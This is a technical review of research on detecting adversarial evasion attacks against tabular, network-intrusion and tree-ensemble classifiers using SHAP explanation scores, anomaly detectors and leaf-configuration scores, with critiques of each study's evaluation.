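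The scheme requires attacked signals with known labels. Dong and colleagues get them by having the transmitter send known signals first, which undergo the same attack as the real signals that follow. With 40 labelled signals instead of 330, accuracy fell by about 9% under the strongest PGD attack and hardly at all under weaker ones. But a receiver that monitors illegal transmitters, one of the uses the paper gives for this technology, can't get labelled samples from them. And if the attacker changes method after the known signals are sent, the defence may delete the wrong points.

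## Tabular data: attacks that leave the importance scores looking normal

Banks, hospitals and telecom operators mostly classify tabular data, where one record may hold an age, a postcode, a yes-or-no answer and a lab result, unlike images and radio signals, which consist of many values of the same kind. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, tested how often SHAP scores reveal attacks on tabular classifiers. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and some of the attacks that escaped detection need only a single query.

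### Why a small change can produce an impossible record

Adding 0.3 to a pixel still leaves a valid image, but adding 0.3 to a patient's number of previous admissions gives a value that no hospital would record. Adding 1 to a category code can turn a heart patient into a brain patient. Attackers can't change some other columns at all, such as date of birth. The usual measures of attack size also work less well on tabular data. $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ make sense only if all features are numeric and share a scale, while $L_0$, the number of changed features, at least reflects how hard it is to alter a record.

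Columns also depend on one another, which *TabAttackBench* (2025) lists among the main differences between tabular data and images. For example, body mass index (BMI) is calculated from height and weight, so changing only the weight produces a record that no real person could have. Itzhakev and colleagues use "coherent" and "consistent" almost interchangeably for a record whose values fit together as they do in genuine data.

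Incoherent records are easier to catch, so every attack in the study includes a repair step. It clips each value to its valid range, restores the right data type and undoes any change to a column that the attacker can't edit. Regression models then recompute the dependent columns. Each model is trained on normal records to predict one column from the others. The models help an attacker who doesn't know the exact formula for a column, as with clinical severity codes that draw on measurements missing from the data. The attacker still has to know which columns are dependent, and the method can't handle columns that depend on each other circularly.

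### Comparing a record with its predicted class

Anomaly detectors usually learn what normal records look like in general. Class-specific anomaly detection (CSAD), which Itzhakev and colleagues propose, learns this separately for each class:

1. The defender sorts the normal training records by class.
2. The defender fits one anomaly detector per class, using only that class's records.
3. When a new record arrives, the classifier predicts its class.
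4. The detector for the predicted class checks the record, and the other detectors play no part.

Suppose an attacker changes three columns of a hateful Twitter account so that the classifier labels it harmless. The other columns are still typical of hateful accounts. "Normal" here means unattacked, so the pool of all normal records includes genuine hateful accounts. The altered account has many close neighbours in that pool and looks ordinary there, but it may stand out among harmless accounts.

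CSAD works with any anomaly detector. For the raw values, Itzhakev and colleagues use an isolation forest and an autoencoder. The isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a record from the rest. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records, making larger errors on unfamiliar ones. It flags a record if this error exceeds the class average by more than two standard deviations.

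The check on SHAP scores is simpler. For each class $c$ and feature $f$, the defender notes the lowest score $m_{f,c}$ and the highest score $M_{f,c}$ among the normal training records of that class. Any score outside this range is anomalous. A record $x$ with predicted class $c$ therefore has

$$A(x) = \bigl|\{\, f : \phi_f(x) \notin [\,m_{f,c},\, M_{f,c}\,] \,\}\bigr|$$

anomalous scores. The importance-based anomaly detection rate is the share of attacked records with $A(x) \ge 1$. The other measure, the average number of anomalous SHAP features per sample, is the mean of $A(x)$. If three attacked records have 0, 1 and 5 anomalous scores, the rate is 67% and the average is 2. Both measures cover only attacks that actually fooled the classifier.

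### Three data sets and seven attacks

| Data set | Records | Rarer class | Features (editable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 4,971 Twitter users | 544 hateful users | 115 (109) |
| ICU | 83,978 intensive care patients | 7,915 who died | 74 (45) |
| VideoTQ | 54,825 streamed broadcasts | 10,000 in high resolution | 23 (9) |

Hate and ICU are public data sets, while VideoTQ comes from RADCOM, a company that monitors service quality for telecom operators. The group attacked four tree-based classifiers on each data set. Three of them, gradient boosting, LightGBM and XGBoost, add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth, a random forest, averages trees grown independently. Accuracy was 88–92% on Hate, 77–80% on ICU and 98–99% on VideoTQ.

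The scores come from TreeSHAP, and the choice between its marginal and conditional versions matters more for tabular data than for other kinds of data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two versions can give contradictory values when columns such as age and account balance are strongly correlated.

Two of the attacks, Boundary and HopSkipJump, query the target and need only its predicted class. They start from a heavily altered record that the classifier gets wrong, then move it back towards the original while keeping it misclassified. They fooled the Hate and ICU classifiers in at least 97.9% of cases, and the VideoTQ classifiers in 50–83%. HopSkipJump used about 120,000 queries per record on Hate and ICU, while Boundary used about 300 on Hate and 900 to 3,500 on ICU.

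The other five are transfer attacks based on earlier work, including *Not all datasets are born equal* by Mathov, Levy and colleagues. The attacker's substitute model is a neural network trained on as much data as the target's developers had, and each attack sends the real classifier a single query. The attacks differ in how the attacker chooses which columns to change. In one, the attacker picks them at random. In the other four, the attacker trains a separate tree model, computes its SHAP scores and picks the most important columns, so the attacker uses explanation scores too. All five also change columns that correlate with the chosen ones. The attack with random columns fooled the Hate classifiers in 3–14% of cases, compared with 20–86% for the attacks with important columns. On VideoTQ, all five succeeded about half the time.

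### How many attacks the SHAP scores revealed

The table gives the share of successful attacks with at least one anomalous SHAP score, from the lowest to the highest of the four classifiers.

| Attack | Hate | ICU | VideoTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 26–100% | 0.1–29% | 5–67% |
| HopSkipJump | 31–97% | 0.2–19% | 1.5–88% |
| Transfer, random columns | 64–100% | 4–22% | 0–3.4% |
| Transfer, gradient boosting importance | 80–100% | 0.5–18% | 0–3.4% |
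| Transfer, LightGBM importance | 76–81% | 0–4.2% | 0–51% |
| Transfer, XGBoost importance | 22–70% | 0–6.9% | 0.6–90% |
| Transfer, random forest importance | 25–50% | 0.7–5.6% | 1–79% |

The best results are on the Hate dataset, where every Boundary attack on the gradient boosting classifier produced at least one anomalous score and the average attack produced 7.7. However, some of the 100% detection rates are based on very few records. The random-column attack fooled the random forest on only 2.7% of the attack set. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 182 records, so the 100% detection rate for this attack is based on about five.

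On the ICU dataset, the SHAP check caught fewer than 10% of the attacks in 23 of the 28 combinations of attack and classifier, and it never caught more than 4% on the random forest. The Boundary attack fooled XGBoost on 99.9% of patients, and the check flagged only 3.5% of these successful attacks, so about 96% of all attempts succeeded unnoticed.

Detection rates on VideoTQ vary widely. Itzhakev and colleagues describe most of the rates for several transfer attacks as below 1%, but in their table only seven of the 20 combinations of transfer attack and classifier are below 1%. Three are exactly 1.0%, two are 3.4%, and the other eight are between 18% and 90%. Against the gradient boosting classifier, the detection rate was 0.4% when the attack changed random columns and 90.3% when it chose them by XGBoost importance, and a defender can't know in advance which of these an attacker will try.

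A high detection rate also matters less when the attack rarely works. On Hate, changing randomly chosen columns fooled the gradient boosting classifier in 13.7% of attempts, and the check caught all the successful ones. Changing columns chosen by random forest importance fooled the same classifier in 85.7% of attempts, and the check caught only 25.6% of the successful ones. About 64% of these attempts therefore succeeded without an anomalous score, after one query each. The transfer attacks on Hate typically changed only about seven columns.

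### The missing false positive rate

Itzhakev and colleagues set the isolation forest to the same false positive rate as the autoencoder, but they give no false positive rate for the SHAP check. It has a rough upper bound if a new normal record comes from the same population as the $n$ training records of its class. Each of the record's scores falls outside the training range only if it is the lowest or highest of $n+1$ values, which has a probability of at most about $2/(n+1)$. With $d$ features, the chance that at least one score falls outside is at most about $2d/(n+1)$.

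For ICU patients who died, with 74 features and 7,915 records, the ceiling is about 2%. For hateful users, with 115 features and 544 records, it is 42%, or higher if some of those records are not in the training set. The real rate may be much lower, since correlated features tend to leave their ranges together. But the group also removed outliers before training, which narrows the ranges, and a service can't remove genuine outliers from its traffic as easily. The high detection rates on Hate may partly reflect a check that readily flags any record, whether or not it is an attack.

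The same gap affects the comparison between CSAD and a single range for all classes. CSAD usually detected more attacks. For the VideoTQ random forest, the detection rate rose from 0% to 67% for Boundary and from 0% to 88% for HopSkipJump. Itzhakev and colleagues report that the advantage is statistically significant on all three data sets. However, the range for all classes contains the range for each class, so CSAD must flag every record that the wider range flags, attacked or not. CSAD's detection rate therefore can't be lower, and neither can its number of false alarms. Yet in 9 of the 84 comparisons the published CSAD detection rate is lower, in one case 0% against 17%. This is impossible under the definition if both rates refer to the same records and scores.

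### What separates the attacks it caught from those it missed

The number of changed columns does not fully explain the difference. On the Hate dataset, the query-based attacks changed about 103 columns and the transfer attacks about seven. Yet against gradient boosting, the transfer attack that changed random columns produced 8.4 anomalous scores per record, more than the Boundary attack did. The transfer attack guided by random forest importance produced 0.5.

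Itzhakev and colleagues attribute the conspicuous scores to arbitrary changes that break the record's coherence. The width of the normal ranges may also play a part. An important column contributes a lot to some predictions and little to others, so its range is wide. An attacker can shift a column's contribution by 1.5 and stay inside a normal range of −2 to 2, but not inside one of −0.1 to 0.1. This would favour attackers who choose important columns, as on Hate. The pattern isn't a general rule, since it partly reverses on VideoTQ, where important columns were often conspicuous and random ones almost never were.

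The group's explanation for ICU is that only a limited number of columns can be edited and over 30% of the features are categorical. Both limit what an attack can change, so its effect on the scores is small. Sample size may be another reason, but the group didn't test it. Adding records can widen the range between the lowest and highest score but never narrow it, and one extreme patient widens it for everybody. The ICU classifiers had 62,848 training records and the Hate classifiers 3,320. A defender could instead use percentiles, such as the 1st and 99th, which would also provide a threshold to adjust.

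The type of classifier also matters, but its effect varies across datasets. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of network security classifiers, found that attacks shifted TreeSHAP scores more in XGBoost than in random forests, and attributes this to XGBoost adding its trees' outputs while random forests average them. The ICU results fit this explanation, with the lowest rates on the random forest for nearly every attack. On VideoTQ, however, the random forest had the highest rates for both query-based attacks. Whether a shifted score falls outside the normal range depends on the width of that range as well as the size of the shift.

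### One record through both checks

An invented hospital classifier scores BMI, blood pressure and age, and predicts "high risk" if the three scores add up to more than zero. Each score is a coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the background mean. The coefficients are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.03, and the means are 27, 130 and 60. The record also includes height and weight, which the classifier does not use. One patient is 58 years old, 1.70 m tall and weighs 98.3 kg, with a BMI of 34 and a blood pressure of 140. The patient's BMI score is 0.10 × (34 − 27) = 0.70, and the three scores total 0.84, so the classifier predicts high risk.

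An attacker wants the answer "low risk". The input check tests whether each value occurs among the hospital's patients and whether BMI equals weight divided by height squared. The importance check uses the ranges for normal low-risk patients, which are −0.90 to 0.30 for BMI, −0.80 to 0.40 for blood pressure and −1.20 to 0.60 for age.

| Change to the record | BMI score | Pressure score | Age score | Total | Input check | Importance check |
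|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.84 | – | – |
| BMI to 25 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Flag | Pass |
| Blood pressure to 96 | 0.70 | −0.68 | −0.06 | −0.04 | Pass | Flag |
| Weight to 72.3 kg and BMI to 25 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Pass | Pass |

Changing only the BMI gives ordinary scores but contradicts the height and weight. The importance check misses the contradiction because a column that the classifier ignores always scores zero. Lowering the blood pressure gives a record that a real patient could have, but its BMI score of 0.70 is higher than that of any normal low-risk patient. A range computed over all patients would have missed this, since high-risk patients often have such scores. Changing weight and BMI together passes both checks, which is close to what the repair step does for the attacker. Only outside evidence, such as weighing the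 patient again, would expose this change.

In this linear model, each score is only a rescaled feature value, so a range for BMI itself among low-risk patients would have caught the blood pressure attack just as well. In a tree model, the BMI score can also depend on the patient's other values, so it can reveal an unusual combination of ordinary values. The study compares its SHAP ranges with isolation forests and autoencoders, but not with equally simple class-specific ranges on the raw values, so it is unclear how much SHAP itself adds.

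### Importance scores alone or with an input check

In the study, too, each check caught attacks that the other missed. When Boundary attacked the XGBoost classifier on Hate, the isolation forest detected nearly all of the altered records, while the SHAP check detected only 26%. For one transfer attack on VideoTQ, the SHAP check detected over 90% of the altered records and the input detectors almost none. (In the paper's text, this attack used LightGBM importance, but in its table the figure appears under XGBoost importance.) Itzhakev and colleagues conclude that a defender should monitor both the input values and the importance scores.

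The evidence supports that advice over relying on importance scores alone, which would have missed nearly all the attacks on ICU. It doesn't show how well the combination works, because the study reports the two detection rates separately. The share of attacks that at least one check catches could be anywhere from the larger rate to the sum of both, up to 100%. The same limits apply to the combined false alarm rate. It's also unclear which input detector is better, since the latest version of the paper favours the isolation forest and an earlier one favoured the autoencoder.

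*Using image conversion techniques to detect adversarial examples in machine learning models* (Kapri, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't depend on fixed ranges. The method converts each record into an image and compares the predictions and feature attributions for the two forms, on the idea that an attack makes the two sets of results disagree. The paper reports near-perfect detection in most cases across seven data sets when this comparison is combined with a second detector trained on examples. The comparison requires an additional model, as well as a second explanation for every record.

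A defender can also keep highly correlated columns for the input check, even if the classifier doesn't use them. Before training, Itzhakev and colleagues kept only one column from each group with correlations above 90%. This is a common way to simplify a classifier, but it discards the columns most likely to contradict an altered value.

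## Intrusion detection for connected devices: learning what normal explanations look like

The range check on tabular records tests each SHAP score separately, so it can miss a record whose scores are individually normal but unusual in combination. A detector can instead learn how the scores of normal records vary together. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues tried this on the Internet of Things (IoT), networks of connected devices such as cameras, speakers and smart plugs. Their detector caught at least 99% of the attacked records in every test and wrongly flagged 0.45% of the clean ones. Unlike the supervised SHAP signatures for images, it trains without attacked examples. These results are far better than most of those for the range check, but the test was probably easier than a live network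 would be.

### The network and the attacker

The data come from a laboratory network that Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) describe in *CICIoT2023*. They ran 33 kinds of attack, including floods of useless traffic, port scans, password guessing and the Mirai botnet, among 105 devices. Their software cuts the captured traffic into short runs of packets, called windows, and summarizes each window as one record. In the version that Sharma and colleagues used, a record has 39 features, such as the number of packets, their average length and the time between them.

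The reference classifier is a feedforward neural network that labels each record benign or malicious. An evasion attack succeeds if the classifier labels a malicious record, such as a flood against a camera, as benign. Sharma and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows everything about the classifier but nothing about the detector behind it. They used a standard software library to generate FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks against the classifier alone.

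### Rebuilding a normal explanation

The method has four steps:

1. DeepSHAP, the approximation for neural networks, computes 39 scores for each record, using clean training records as the background. The scores form a vector $z$, which Sharma and colleagues call a fingerprint.
2. An autoencoder trains on the fingerprints of clean records only and rebuilds each vector as $\hat z$. Its narrow middle layer prevents plain copying, so it has to learn regularities in the scores.
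3. For a new record, the detector computes the reconstruction error $s = \sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2$.
4. It flags the record if $s$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a classifier has three features: packet count, acknowledgement flags and packet timing. In clean traffic, the flag score is always about half the count score, and the timing score is near zero. An autoencoder with a single number $t$ in its middle layer can then encode the three-score fingerprint as $t$ and reconstruct it as $(2t,\, t,\, 0)$. The value of $t$ that minimizes the error is two fifths of the count score plus one fifth of the flag score. With a threshold of 0.02, the results for three invented records are as follows.

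| Record | Fingerprint | Rebuilt as | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.42, 0.18, 0.03) | (0.408, 0.204, 0) | 0.002 | Pass |
| Attack A | (0.40, 0.05, 0.30) | (0.34, 0.17, 0) | 0.108 | Flag |
| Attack B | (0.20, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.20, 0.10, 0) | 0.003 | Pass |

The autoencoder measures whether the pattern of explanation scores is familiar, so it flags attack A, which breaks the usual proportions between scores. It misses attack B, which shrinks the two main scores together, because the pattern stays familiar even though the scores add up to much less than before.

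Sharma and colleagues set their threshold at 0.02, the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation records, so about 1% of similar clean records should exceed it. The calculation uses no attacked examples, so the defender doesn't need to guess which attack is coming. The classifier still needs labelled intrusions, and someone has to make sure that the traffic treated as clean contains no evasion attacks.

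### What the attacks did to the ranking

The group also ranked the 39 features by SHAP score before and after each attack. Some features hardly changed rank, and others went from near the bottom to near the top.

| Feature | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of packets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledgement flag | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Total size | 20 | 3 | 9 |
| Average packet length | 22 | 6 | 11 |
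| Time between packets | 33 | 2 | 4 |
| Telnet (an old remote login protocol) | 37 | 33 | 10 |

The published DeepFool and FGSM columns list the same scores and ranks for all 39 features. The two attacks work so differently that this is almost certainly a copying error. The detector missed different numbers of FGSM and DeepFool records, which suggests that the attacks themselves were different.

The packet count's steady first place is more likely due to how the data set was built than to the robustness that Sharma and colleagues infer from it. Neto and colleagues used windows of 100 packets for floods and 10 for benign traffic and quieter attacks, to even out the amount of data. The packet count therefore nearly reveals the label. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, measured a median of 10 packets for benign records and 100 for malicious ones. A monitor on a real network can't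 set the window length this way, because it hasn't yet determined whether the traffic is a flood.

Losing this feature need not hurt the classifier. When Tolay removed it and retrained XGBoost, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.00002. But the explanations would change, because they would attribute the predictions to other features. The autoencoder learned normal explanations for a classifier that has access to the window length, and these may look quite different on a network where all windows are equally long. Repeating the experiment without the packet count would be an easy test.

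### Detection results and the clean records behind them

Each test used 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked records. The rival is a model that Sharma and colleagues describe as adversarially trained.

| Attack | Missed by SHAP detector | Missed by rival | AUC, SHAP detector | AUC, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1,023 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| PGD | 0 | 790 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 | 0.999 | 0.969 |

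The SHAP detector wrongly flagged 45 clean records and the rival 265.

Those 45 false alarms are hard to interpret without knowing what the clean records were. "Clean" means not altered by an evasion attack such as FGSM, so a record of a real flooding attack counts as clean. Only 2.3% of the records in the full data set are benign. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 235 benign records, so the false positive rate for benign traffic would be 19% if all 45 false alarms fell on them and zero if none did. This rate matters most on a live network, where most traffic is benign.

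The group's formula for the training fingerprints makes the problem worse because it keeps only records labeled "malicious", although elsewhere the paper refers simply to clean data. The scores sum to the output minus the base value, so a correctly recognized flood has a high sum and one misclassified as benign has a low sum. If the test compared only these two groups, the detector could do well just by inferring the predicted class from the scores. It would then tend to flag ordinary benign records too, since their scores also have a low sum. Using a separate autoencoder for each predicted class, as in CSAD, would avoid this by comparing a disguised flood with genuine benign traffic.

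Duplicate rows may also have helped. Tolay found that 54.8% of the valid rows in this data set are exact copies of other rows. Sharma and colleagues merged 15 of its files and split them into training and test sets, but they don't mention removing duplicates. The autoencoder may therefore have trained on the same fingerprints that it later had to recognize as normal.

Explanations also change without an attack. Tolay made tiny changes to nine traffic features of 100 records and kept only those that left the prediction the same and its confidence within 0.05 of the original. For XGBoost, one of the five most important features typically dropped out of the top five, while the decision tree and the random forest usually kept all five. In all three models, the scores of malicious records shifted more than those of benign ones. For XGBoost, the average shifts were 24% and 13%. The threshold has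 to allow for these shifts, as it does for KernelSHAP's sampling noise.

### Whether the rival had a fair chance

Sharma and colleagues describe the rival inconsistently. They write in one passage that it trains on FGSM examples, as adversarial training requires, and in another that both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data. The results suggest that it did train on FGSM examples and learned to detect them, because it missed 10% of the FGSM records and 8% of those from PGD, a close relative, but 34% of those from DeepFool. If so, the comparison shows that a detector fitted to one attack generalizes badly, which ML-LOO's transfer test had already shown for images. A rival trained on all three attacks, or on PGD as Mądry and colleagues recommend, might have done much better.

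More fundamentally, the two models have different tasks. An adversarially trained classifier succeeds if it labels a doctored flood "malicious", because the operator gets the alarm, even without learning that somebody doctored the record. The study scores both models on whether they label the record "adversarial", which is not the classifier's task. The separate robustness table doesn't resolve this mismatch, because its "adversarial accuracy" is the detection rate under another name and its "attack success rate" is the share of attacked records that the detector missed.

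A fair test would count the doctored intrusions that get past the whole system. Suppose 1,000 doctored floods reach each of two systems. The first, an adversarially trained classifier, lets 100 through. The second has an ordinary classifier that lets 800 through, but a detector behind it catches 99% of those, leaving 8. The system with the detector does better in this invented case, but it would do worse if the adversarially trained classifier let only 5 through. The study doesn't report how many attacks fooled each classifier, which a real comparison would require. It also omits the reference classifier's clean accuracy and the attack budget $\epsilon$. Combining the two defences would also be natural.

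### Explanation drift in recurrent networks

In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) measured a different signal, the distance between a record's explanations before and after an attack. Their classifiers are two common types of recurrent network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step and carry a memory from one step to the next. Each input is five consecutive traffic records from TON_IoT, another public data set, and the classifier chooses between normal traffic and nine kinds of attack.

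| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean traffic | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Accuracy under FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 | 60.9% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy under PGD, $\epsilon$ = 0.1 (subset) | 32.8% | 35.2% |
| Predictions changed by FGSM | 37.4% | 47.0% |

The two designs are equally good on clean traffic, and neither is consistently sturdier under attack. The averages also hide large differences between classes. Under FGSM, both networks still recognized most normal traffic but almost no password or injection attacks. (Some figures for single classes differ between the paper's text and its tables.)

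For $F$ features, the drift of a record $x$ with attacked version $x'$ is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} \bigl|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\bigr| .$$

A second measure, overlap, is the share of the most important features that stay the same. A rule flags a record if the drift is high or the overlap is low. On 100 records, the rule had an AUC of 0.82 for the LSTM and 0.75 for the GRU, and a small logistic regression on six such measures raised these to 0.88 and 0.87. On 2,000 records, with a faster SHAP method, the rule's AUC fell to 0.70 and 0.73. It caught 72% and 71% of the positives and wrongly flagged 15% and 14% of the negatives. Maseno and colleagues conclude that drift is a useful secondary signal but can't serve as a defence on its own.

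The experiment doesn't support even that. To compute $D(x)$, a defender needs the original record, which a deployed detector doesn't have. A defender who had both versions could just compare them. In the test with 100 records, positives are records whose prediction changed under attack, and negatives are those whose prediction stayed the same. Every record had an attacked version, so the test separates successful attacks from failed ones. The larger test appears to use the same labels, since its published rates imply that 37% and 47% of the records were positives, almost exactly the shares of predictions that FGSM changed. Neither test measures how often ordinary traffic would set off the alarm.

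The study confirms that successful attacks tend to change explanations differently from failed ones. To use this on a deployed system, a defender would need a substitute for the clean version of the traffic. One candidate is the previous sequence between the same two devices, and Maseno and colleagues could test it with their data. This substitute would fail against an intruder who alters the traffic from the first packet on.

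### Could these records come from real packets?

An attacker on a network sends packets, and the monitor computes each record from them, so an altered record is only a threat if some sequence of packets would produce it. FGSM and PGD don't apply this constraint and can change every feature independently. In a flood of identical packets, for example, the minimum, average and maximum packet lengths are equal. FGSM may raise the minimum and lower the maximum, which produces an impossible record whose minimum is larger than its maximum. The rise of the Telnet feature under PGD probably has a similar cause, with PGD giving small Telnet values to records that had no Telnet traffic. Simple rules could catch such records without Shapley values.

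Maseno and colleagues' recurrent networks take overlapping sequences as input, so one traffic record can appear in up to five of them. FGSM alters each sequence separately, so the attack may require the same record to have five different values at once.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks produce impossible records. They ran seven attacks on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion data set, and checked whether each altered record had exactly one protocol, with a service and connection flag that the protocol allows. Up to 80.3% of the records failed. Discarding them reduced the damage to the classifier by 52% to 99.8% for most attacks. They found that JSMA, which changes few features, was the most practical attack, while FGSM and PGD were among the least suitable. These percentages may not apply to CICIoT2023, whose features are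 averages over a window of packets. A protocol feature of 0.3 is impossible for a single connection but valid for a window in which three of ten packets use that protocol.

A traffic record can obey every rule and still be useless to the attacker, so *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) also requires that the traffic achieve its malicious purpose. For example, an intruder can make a flood look more like normal traffic by leaving more time between packets, but this lowers the packet rate, and a slow enough flood does no harm.

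Such constraints don't make intrusion detectors safe. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an attack that respected the rules of the data still succeeded on most inputs tried, and another worked by changing about 4% of the features. The attacks that the SHAP detector caught so well may therefore be mostly ones that nobody could send. Feasible attacks that change two or three features would probably disturb the fingerprint less, and the detector's study didn't include any.

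### The price of explaining every record

Sharma and colleagues consider their method fast enough for devices with limited resources, but they ran it on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card, and give no time per record. Tolay timed SHAP on the same kind of records, though for tree-based classifiers on an ordinary PC. The table gives the results for a batch of 5,000 records.

| Classifier | SHAP time per record | Records explained per second | SHAP time relative to prediction |
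|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.29 ms | 3,399 | 358 times |
| Decision tree | 1.13 ms | 886 | 13,026 times |
| Random forest | 140 ms | 7 | 28,217 times |

With windows of ten packets, XGBoost could keep up with about 34,000 packets a second and the random forest with about 71. XGBoost's speed depends on large batches, and a single record on its own took 3.3 ms, more than ten times the time per record in a large batch. DeepSHAP may be faster or slower than this, and a small device at the edge of the network would be slower than a PC.

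Explaining only some of the records saves time. Explaining only those that the classifier calls malicious would halve the work on a balanced mix of traffic, but it would skip every intrusion that the classifier missed, and an evasion detector is meant to find those. Explaining only uncertain predictions, with a probability between 0.40 and 0.60, saves more than 99.5% of the work but misses nearly all intrusions. Tolay's best policy explains the records called malicious, plus those called benign but given a slightly raised probability of being malicious. With a cutoff of 0.0065 for XGBoost, it covered 95% of the missed intrusions on the balanced mix and saved 23% of the work. At the published rates, it still explains about half of all benign records, so it would save less than half the work even on a network with few intrusions.

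These were ordinary intrusions that the classifier happened to miss. An attacker can keep altering a record until its probability falls below 0.0065, and the system would then never compute an explanation for it.

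## Tree ensembles in service: leaf patterns and the handling of alarms

A classifier made of decision trees provides a signal that takes less computation than Shapley values. Every input ends up in exactly one leaf of each tree, and those leaves alone determine the prediction. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that flags an input if its combination of leaves is unlike any that the classifier produced on its training data. The detector needs neither a second model nor explanation scores. It clearly beat ML-LOO on eight data sets, though the comparison put ML-LOO at a disadvantage.

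### The leaves an input reaches

The output configuration of an input $x$ is the ordered list of leaves $(l_1, \dots, l_M)$ that it reaches in the $M$ trees of the ensemble. Two inputs with the same configuration always get the same answer. The number of possible configurations grows quickly. For a data set of 20,600 California housing records with only eight features, an XGBoost model with eight small trees has 385,214 possible configurations, or nearly 19 per record, so most of them never occur in training.

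Devos and colleagues suspect that evasion attacks push inputs into these unused leaf configurations. A small, carefully chosen change moves the input across several thresholds at once. Some trees switch to leaves typical of the wrong class while others stay in leaves typical of the correct one, and few genuine inputs produce that mixture.

To measure this, the defender stores the configurations of all correctly classified training examples, sorted by class. If the classifier assigns a new input to class $c$, and $R_c$ is the set of stored configurations for that class, the score is

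$$\text{OC-score}(x) = \min_{(l'_1,\dots,l'_M)\, \in\, R_c} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,l_m \neq l'_m\,].$$

The sum counts the trees in which two configurations differ, and the minimum is the count for the most similar stored configuration. An input that reaches exactly the same leaves as some training example scores 0.

Suppose a traffic classifier has five trees with four leaves each. Leaves 1 and 2 vote "benign", leaves 3 and 4 vote "malicious", and the majority wins. The stored benign configurations are A = (1, 1, 2, 1, 3), B = (1, 2, 2, 1, 1) and C = (2, 1, 1, 2, 1). An intruder's flood reaches the leaves (3, 4, 3, 3, 1), and the classifier labels it malicious by four votes to one. The intruder then changes the timing slightly, which moves the record to leaf 2 in the third and fourth trees. The classifier now labels it benign by three votes to two.

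| Record classified as benign | Leaves | Differs from A | From B | From C | OC-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign record | (1, 1, 2, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Doctored flood | (3, 4, 2, 2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rare benign record | (2, 2, 1, 3, 2) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A rule that flags scores above 2 catches the doctored flood, but it also flags the rare benign record. The doctored flood differs from its original in only two trees, so if a similar flood were in the training data, comparing the doctored flood with training records from both classes would give a score of 2 and miss the attack. Comparing it only with records from the predicted class avoids this, as in Itzhakev and colleagues' class-specific detector.

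*Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022), an earlier version of the work, tested whether attacks disturb the leaves more than other changes do by comparing each attack with a random change of the same maximum size to the same number of features. The attacks generally moved the input to a different leaf in far more trees. The gap was smaller on data with few features, where even a random change is likely to hit a feature that many trees use. The 2023 paper adds a proof that attacked inputs have a higher expected score than normal ones, but the proof assumes that attacks reach configurations with few normal inputs nearby. Since that assumption is most of what a defender wants to know, the case for the method rests on the experiments.

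### How the leaf score compared with ML-LOO

The 2023 experiments used eight data sets with 8 to 784 features and 13,800 to 581,000 records, including house values, forest types, web spam and handwritten digits. On each, Devos and colleagues trained XGBoost, a random forest and GROOT, a random forest that chooses its splits to resist attacks. They then ran four attacks, all of which work on trees:

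- The Kantchelian attack finds the closest input that the classifier gets wrong.
- The LT-attack starts from a random misclassified input and moves it towards the original in steps.
- Veritas searches within a fixed budget for the input with the most confident wrong answer.
- Cube makes random changes and keeps those that help. It is the only one of the four that doesn't look inside the model.

Each test set contained 500 examples from each attack and 2,000 unaltered inputs. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over the eight data sets. The ambiguity score flags inputs the classifier is unsure about, and the local outlier factor flags inputs in sparse regions of the data.

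| Detector | XGBoost | Random forest | GROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-score | 0.90–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Ambiguity | 0.74–0.96 | 0.77–0.97 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.53–0.73 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.69–0.90 |
| Isolation forest | 0.50–0.62 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.55–0.84 |
| ML-LOO | 0.49–0.93 | 0.36–0.93 | 0.04–0.86 |

ML-LOO was the only detector in the test that used explanation scores, and in 10 of the 24 combinations it did worse than guessing. Its lowest AUC was 0.04. In that case almost every attacked input had a narrower spread of scores than a normal one, so a rule that flagged narrow spreads would have reached 0.96. The scores did react to the attack, but their spread narrowed, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it widened on images.

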